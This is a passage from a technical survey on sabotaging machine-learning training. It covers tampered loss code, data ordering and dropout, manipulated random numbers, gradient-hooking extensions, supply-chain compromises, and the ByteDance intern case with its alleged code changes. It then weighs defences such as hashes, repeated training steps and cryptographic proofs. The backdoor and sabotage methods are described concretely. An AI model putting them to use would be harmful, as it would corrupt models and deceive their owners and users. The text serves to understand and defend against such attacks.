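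| Access | the loss code | the flow of data, plus a model to rank them | the dropout layer, and labels to aim at a chosen class |
| Damage | a backdoor or a hidden second task | failed or slower training, or a less reliable backdoor | failed training, or errors in one class |
| Normal accuracy | falls by less than half a point | collapses, or hardly changes with the backdoor | collapses, or stays about the same |
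| Traces | added code, extra computation, a changed graph | sorted losses, repeated or missing pictures | poor precision or recall in one class, non-random choice of units |

Of the three attackers, the blind attacker needs to know the least about his victim and has the most precise control over the result. But anyone who reads and understands the loss code can see his change. The data-ordering attacker can work outside the training program, for example in the storage system, where nobody reviewing the program would look.

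The dropout attack needs more access than its description suggests. A dropout layer doesn't normally receive the labels, so Yuan and colleagues had to pass them in separately. They admit that their version takes about as much effort as modifying the training framework. An attacker who can do that could instead change the loss to plant a backdoor that a test of each class would miss.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that an attacker would choose dropout because it offers deniability, since an unaltered layer could have dropped the same units by chance. This is plausible for a single batch, but quickly becomes less so as the pattern repeats. At r = 0.5, a given set of ten units is dropped for one example about once in 1,024 times, and for two examples in a row about once in a million. The attacker can therefore deny the tampering only as long as nobody records which units the layer dropped.

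Computers choose the examples and units with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. If the owner keeps the seed and the honest code, he can work out later which examples and units the training program should have chosen, without the great deal of storage needed to record every choice. The graph check wouldn't help, because changing the order of the data or the choice of units doesn't have to change the operations in the graph.

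### Attacks on the random numbers themselves

A record of the random numbers used in training is of little use if the attacker chose them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company uses the prescribed algorithm and the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. It can then get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

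For one learning method, random Fourier features, they prove that no efficient test can tell the resulting classifier from an honest one, even if the bank sees the finished model, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem. They have a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer. Both methods depend heavily on features drawn at random, and the paper leaves open whether the same is possible for other popular training algorithms.

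If nobody can detect such a backdoor afterwards, the bank has to prevent it. The bank could supply the random numbers, require a proof that the company drew them properly, or have several servers generate them together, which is secure as long as one server is honest. For dropout, Yuan and colleagues suggest generating the numbers inside protected hardware that signs them.

Random numbers also matter outside training. Some methods add random noise to a classifier's input many times and count the classifier's answers to certify that it will resist small changes to the input. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack on a library's random number generator that distorts this noise and so falsifies the certificate.

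Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how popular machine-learning frameworks handle randomness. To their knowledge, none of the frameworks tests its random number generators with the standard statistical test suites. Some also use seeds that an outsider could guess. TensorFlow Federated, for example, adds noise to protect participants' data, but derives the seed from the server's clock. An attacker who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try, and can subtract the noise after finding the right one.

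Their defence, RNGGuard, finds the functions in a library that use random numbers and replaces unsafe generators when the program runs. It raised the time for one epoch of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds. A second mode, which also tests whether the numbers follow the expected distribution, took 132 seconds per epoch. RNGGuard detected the change when Prabhu and colleagues replaced a network's normally distributed starting weights with uniformly distributed ones.

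It would probably have more trouble with a careful version of the dropout attack, in which the layer requests proper random numbers and then ignores them. The numbers would pass every test, but testing them cannot show whether the program used them.

### Tampering elsewhere in the training software

An attacker who can access the gradients doesn't have to change the loss, the data or the random numbers. In *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a malicious extension for software that runs neural networks, perhaps disguised as a tool that speeds up training. The extension acts after the program computes the gradients and before it updates the weights.

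An accomplice adds one poisoned picture with an invisible mark to the training data. When the extension detects the mark, it enlarges that picture's gradient and stores it for reuse with later batches. This one picture was enough for a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Rahaman and colleagues say that ordinary backdoor attacks need to poison 5% to 10% of the data, although Spelter and colleagues succeeded by poisoning one record in 100,000 on network traffic.

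The extension can do this because, unlike a poisoned data set, it can monitor training and react to it. ONNX Runtime gives a registered extension direct access to the gradients during training, while PyTorch offers narrower entry points. Five malware scanners found nothing suspicious. Comparing the graph that produces the loss would probably miss the attack too, because the tampering happens after the loss is computed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had assumed that their attacker could not change this part of the program.

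Several organisations can train a model together without showing one another their data by computing on it in encrypted form. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) describes how one of them can still alter individual steps of the computation if the method assumes that every participant follows the rules.

Other attackers change the training code to steal data. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024), an altered loss and network structure make it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set. This attacker is also blind, meaning he can't watch the code run. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) goes further and hides the training data in the finished model's weights, from which the attacker later reconstructs it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain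 Model Code Backdoors* (2026) uses a similar idea against companies that adapt a language model on their own computers. The code that comes with the model searches the company's data for secrets and trains the model to reveal them.

*ShadowLogic* (2025) extends the idea of a trusted graph to finished models. It places a backdoor in a released model's graph without changing the weights, so a check of the weights finds nothing, and it recommends signing the whole graph and keeping a public register of approved ones. These measures protect the model that people download, but they would miss a backdoor learned through a corrupted loss, because that backdoor is in the weights and the graph would look normal. To detect it, the owner has to check the training itself. *OVIG* (2026) does this by repeating parts of the training, and *SciCheck* (2026) does it by combining statistics with spot checks.

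There is some precedent for the access these attacks need. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists several real compromises of machine-learning software. In one from 2022, a package that PyTorch depended on stole users' SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. The reported harm was theft, but code in that position could also have changed how a model learned.

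## Sabotage of training at ByteDance, and how a training run can be checked

An insider carried out the best-known real case of interference with training. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that an intern had disrupted the training of one of its models, but how he did it is still disputed.

### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

ByteDance issued its statement on 19 October, after much speculation on Chinese social media. Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company had dismissed the intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. According to TechNode (2024), the company said he was on its commercialisation technology team and had not worked with its AI Lab. It also said the incident had not affected online operations or any other commercial project.

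Posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and cost millions of dollars, or tens of millions in some posts. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated but published no figure of its own. Two days later, the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, still put the damage at $10 million.

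Accounts of the technique came from anonymous sources. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* lists a rumour that the intern had used malware from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, because he was unhappy with how his team divided its resources. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP described an audio recording on an anonymous web page in which he allegedly admitted uploading "malicious code". The Hugging Face rumour is technically plausible, since some model files can contain code that runs when a program loads them, but ByteDance did not confirm it.

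In an internal notice of 5 November, quoted by 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech, 2026), ByteDance confirmed that the motive was dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. According to the notice, the intern wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training, which wasted resources.

### The lawsuit

ByteDance sued him in Beijing that month. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*. The damages it sought were about a ninth of the loss in the Fortune headline.

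The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, Phoenix Tech reported. According to Phoenix Tech's summary of a Bloomberg article, Bloomberg saw a copy of the ruling and reported that the court also ordered the intern to forfeit his wages. The intern has said that the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

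### Two accounts of the technique

According to 字母榜 (Zimubang, 2026), the intern said in an interview that month that he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He said this colleague had been taking other people's computing resources and shutting down their programs. He admitted his response was wrong but denied "poisoning" anything or touching anyone else's experiments.

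Former colleagues answered with a long statement online. They say the sabotage began in March 2024, three months before the date in ByteDance's notice, and affected two projects, a small one on image generation and a much larger one on video. Phoenix Tech looked into three of the statement's signatories and found that two were joint first authors on the video project. They are well placed to know what happened, but they are also the injured party. Z Finance (2026), which describes the alleged code in the most detail, reports that the intern had not publicly answered the new allegations. No court is known to have upheld them.

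In the intern's account, he only stopped programs from running, which wastes time but doesn't alter the learning algorithm or teach a model anything false. The colleagues describe logic corruption in several parts of the training program and tampering with a model's stored numbers. ByteDance's phrase "written and altered code" could fit either account.

### The changes the colleagues describe

The first alleged change concerned a pretrained language model that the image project used to interpret text. The colleagues say the intern added random noise e to its weights w, then rescaled the result to its original length:

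w′ = ‖w‖(w + e)/‖w + e‖.

A monitor that checked only the length of w would not detect the change. If the noise is as long as w and unrelated to it, w′ points about 45 degrees away from w. The rescaling preserves only the length, so Z Finance goes too far in claiming that all the usual statistics would look normal. The project recovered after its lead author downloaded a fresh copy of the weights, although nobody knew at the time what had gone wrong.

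Other alleged changes affected the weight update. An altered optimiser sometimes added the gradient step ηg to the weights instead of subtracting it, which makes the model worse. In large training jobs, each machine often keeps its own copy of the model and applies the same averaged gradient, so a single machine with the wrong sign would be 2ηg away from the others after one step. A second altered file doubled the step size while the logs showed normal values, according to 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026).

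The colleagues also published what they say is an altered version of the code that divides the data among machines. All the machines normally shuffle the data with the same seed, then each takes a different part of the shuffled list. The altered code took the seed from the clock, in billionths of a second, so each machine shuffled differently. With 100 machines, the chance that none of them picks a given example in one epoch is

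(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of the data would therefore go unused in each epoch, while other examples would appear several times. Z Finance writes that some examples were repeated dozens of times. That is very unlikely within one epoch, where a given example has about a one in 13 million chance of appearing even ten times. Over many epochs, the uneven use would largely average out. The more serious harm was probably that nobody could repeat a failed run to find the cause.

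Another alleged change made a machine occasionally skip the step in which all the machines exchange results, leaving the rest waiting. Z Finance puts the probability of a skip between 2⁻¹⁸ and 2⁻²¹. If 256 processes ran this code, one of them would skip an exchange after about 1,000 to 8,000 exchanges on average. A single machine with eight processes would run 32 times as long before failing. This would help explain why engineers who tested a suspect machine on its own found nothing wrong.

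According to the statement, a team member found the altered data-loading code on one machine on 30 July. Only the machine's owner and the intern had logged in to it, and the intern said he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found files in the intern's personal directory that appeared to match months of unexplained failures. The colleagues add that he had attended the meetings about those failures, so he would have known what the engineers planned to check next.

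### Software packages and pretrained components

An outsider can reach the same code by compromising a package that the training program installs. In December 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. They added it while an automated system was building the package, so it never appeared in the source code that reviewers read. In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a self-copying worm in more than 500 JavaScript packages, which stole developers' access keys. The attackers in these cases reportedly stole computing power and credentials, with no sign that they altered how any model learned. But stolen keys can let an attacker publish a new version of someone else's package, and that version could contain a corrupted update rule.

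Attackers can also tamper with pretrained components. Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, found that 13.8% of 27,123 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 used at least one of seven popular components. They altered a component of a skin cancer classifier so that the classifier misdiagnosed one chosen patient. The attack always succeeded, although it changed each affected parameter by less than 0.001 and the classification of other patients by less than 2.5%. They report altering 3.3% of the parameters in the abstract but 3.3 per thousand in the main text.

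This attack changes parameters but not the training code. It can still survive further training, particularly when the developer trains only the final classifier and leaves the supplied component unchanged.

### Bugs that data can trigger

An attacker may not need to tamper with any software if the library already contains a suitable bug. Suppose a malformed request makes the shop's program record the request's length as NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. Any average that includes NaN is also NaN, and every test of whether a number exceeds NaN is false, so the detector would flag nothing. Under the average-out rule, every later average would also be NaN, so this would last until someone restarted the detector.

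*Summoning Demons* looked for similar bugs in real software. Its method, steered fuzzing, starts with an input whose correct answer is known, such as a photograph of a face. A standard testing tool changes the file at random and looks for versions that crash the program. The researchers suppressed ordinary crashes and made the program crash whenever it failed to find the face, so the tool searched for wrong answers instead. After 10.1 million variations, it produced a picture that Google Photos displayed correctly but in which OpenCV, a widely used vision library, detected no face.

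The researchers found seven bugs and could exploit six. The most relevant to learning was in Malheur, a program that groups malicious software by behaviour. One corrupted file could overwrite the program's table of measurements in memory, including the rows that described other people's files, whereas a data poisoner normally controls only the examples he sends. For the demonstration, the researchers had to switch off a common protection that randomises where programs keep data in memory.

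Three of the bugs received entries in the public catalogue of security flaws because they allowed an attacker to crash a program or run their own code. Bugs that only led to wrong predictions or groupings received none, and developers marked many of them "WONTFIX". In 2016 at least, a flaw that quietly corrupted a model seems to have been considered less serious than one that crashed a program.

### Checking the code

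The easiest precaution is to check that the installed program is the one people reviewed. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one bit. The developers sign the hash of the approved version, and the training system compares it with the hash of the installed file, which takes seconds for an ordinary library. The intern's colleagues at ByteDance say that the intern restored the altered files' dates and permissions. This could hide the changes from a check of file dates, but not from a comparison of hashes.

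An attacker with administrator rights could also alter the program that makes the comparison, so that program should run on a separate machine. A signature shows only who approved a file. In the Ultralytics case, the official build system produced the malicious package, so its signature would have been valid.

### Repeating part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking the computation itself. They mainly wanted owners to be able to prove that they had trained a model, but the same records can help to expose tampering. The trainer saves the model every k steps, along with a record of the data and settings used. A verifier loads a saved model θₜ, repeats the next k steps and accepts the result θ̂ₜ₊ₖ if

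‖θ̂ₜ₊ₖ − θₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ,

where δ allows for small differences between computers.

If the attacker has tampered with a share s of these segments and the verifier repeats q of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)^q.

If a tenth of a run's 1,000 segments are bad, checking 29 segments gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one and requires repeating about 3% of the run. Short attacks are much harder to find. The data-ordering attack that lasted for one epoch in 100 would affect only ten segments, and 29 checks would find it about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would require repeating about 26% of the run.

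The checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the verifier needs those as well as the weights. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes 84 gigabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints take 84 terabytes.

Jia and colleagues saved effort by checking only the largest updates, because they expected that a forger would have to make big jumps. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forger can include a few genuine large updates for the verifier to check and invent the rest. The forger can also claim to have used such small steps that any false update falls within the tolerance δ.

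The tolerance also helps someone who tampers with genuine training. Each check starts from a saved model that may contain earlier tampering, so deviations of δ per segment in the same direction can add up to 1,000δ over 1,000 segments. The shop's nightly test on trusted requests had the same weakness.

### Making different computers agree

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different types of GPU add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results drift apart even without tampering.

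*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove these differences. Both computers calculate with extra precision and round each intermediate result to the same coarser precision. Their results then nearly always agree, except when a value lies almost exactly between two rounded values. For example, if one computer gets 0.2499999 and the other gets 0.2500001, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.2 and 0.3. The trainer therefore records which way he rounded borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

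With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical models, both for an image network with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor no longer needs a tolerance and can compare hashes. If the final models differ, he can find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. But he has to repeat the whole run first, and the extra precision makes training slower. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of arithmetic operations on every type of hardware.

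The table shows how two of these checks would apply to the changes the ByteDance colleagues describe, based on how the checks work. Nobody has reported trying them on the alleged code.

| Alleged change | Compare files with trusted hashes | Repeat sampled steps on a clean machine |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a pretrained model | finds it | misses it if the repeat uses the same altered weights |
| Reversed or doubled steps | finds it | finds it if the sample includes an affected step |
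| Shuffling by the clock | finds it | cannot reproduce the step, which is a warning in itself |
| Skipped exchanges between machines | finds it | misses it, because the completed steps are correct |
| Stopping another person's job | misses it | misses it |

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training lets a verifier check the computation without repeating it or seeing the data. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the data, a short code that prevents him from substituting other data later. He then writes the training steps as a large set of equations and proves that he knows values that satisfy them all.

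In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) produced such a proof for an image network with 10 million weights. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training had lasted. Generating it took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 pictures. One pass through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 such steps, so proving it would take more than a month. Repeating the training takes far less computation, but the auditor must be allowed to see the data.

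### A faithful run of a bad program

Both methods show that a specified program ran on specified data. If the specification includes a loss function with a hidden backdoor, an honest auditor will reproduce the backdoor exactly, and a cryptographic proof will confirm that the trainer computed the loss correctly. An auditor who installs the same compromised library as the trainer will also reproduce the tampering. Using a separately written library would help, although its rounding would probably differ.

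The random numbers have to be part of the specification too. Someone other than the trainer should supply the seed, after the trainer has committed to the data and the code. Otherwise the trainer could try many seeds and submit the best run with a valid proof.

None of these checks would stop the shop's first attacker. An auditor would need the stored log of 700,000 requests to repeat the nightly updates, and would find that the updates had correctly raised the average from 80 to 83.8 characters.
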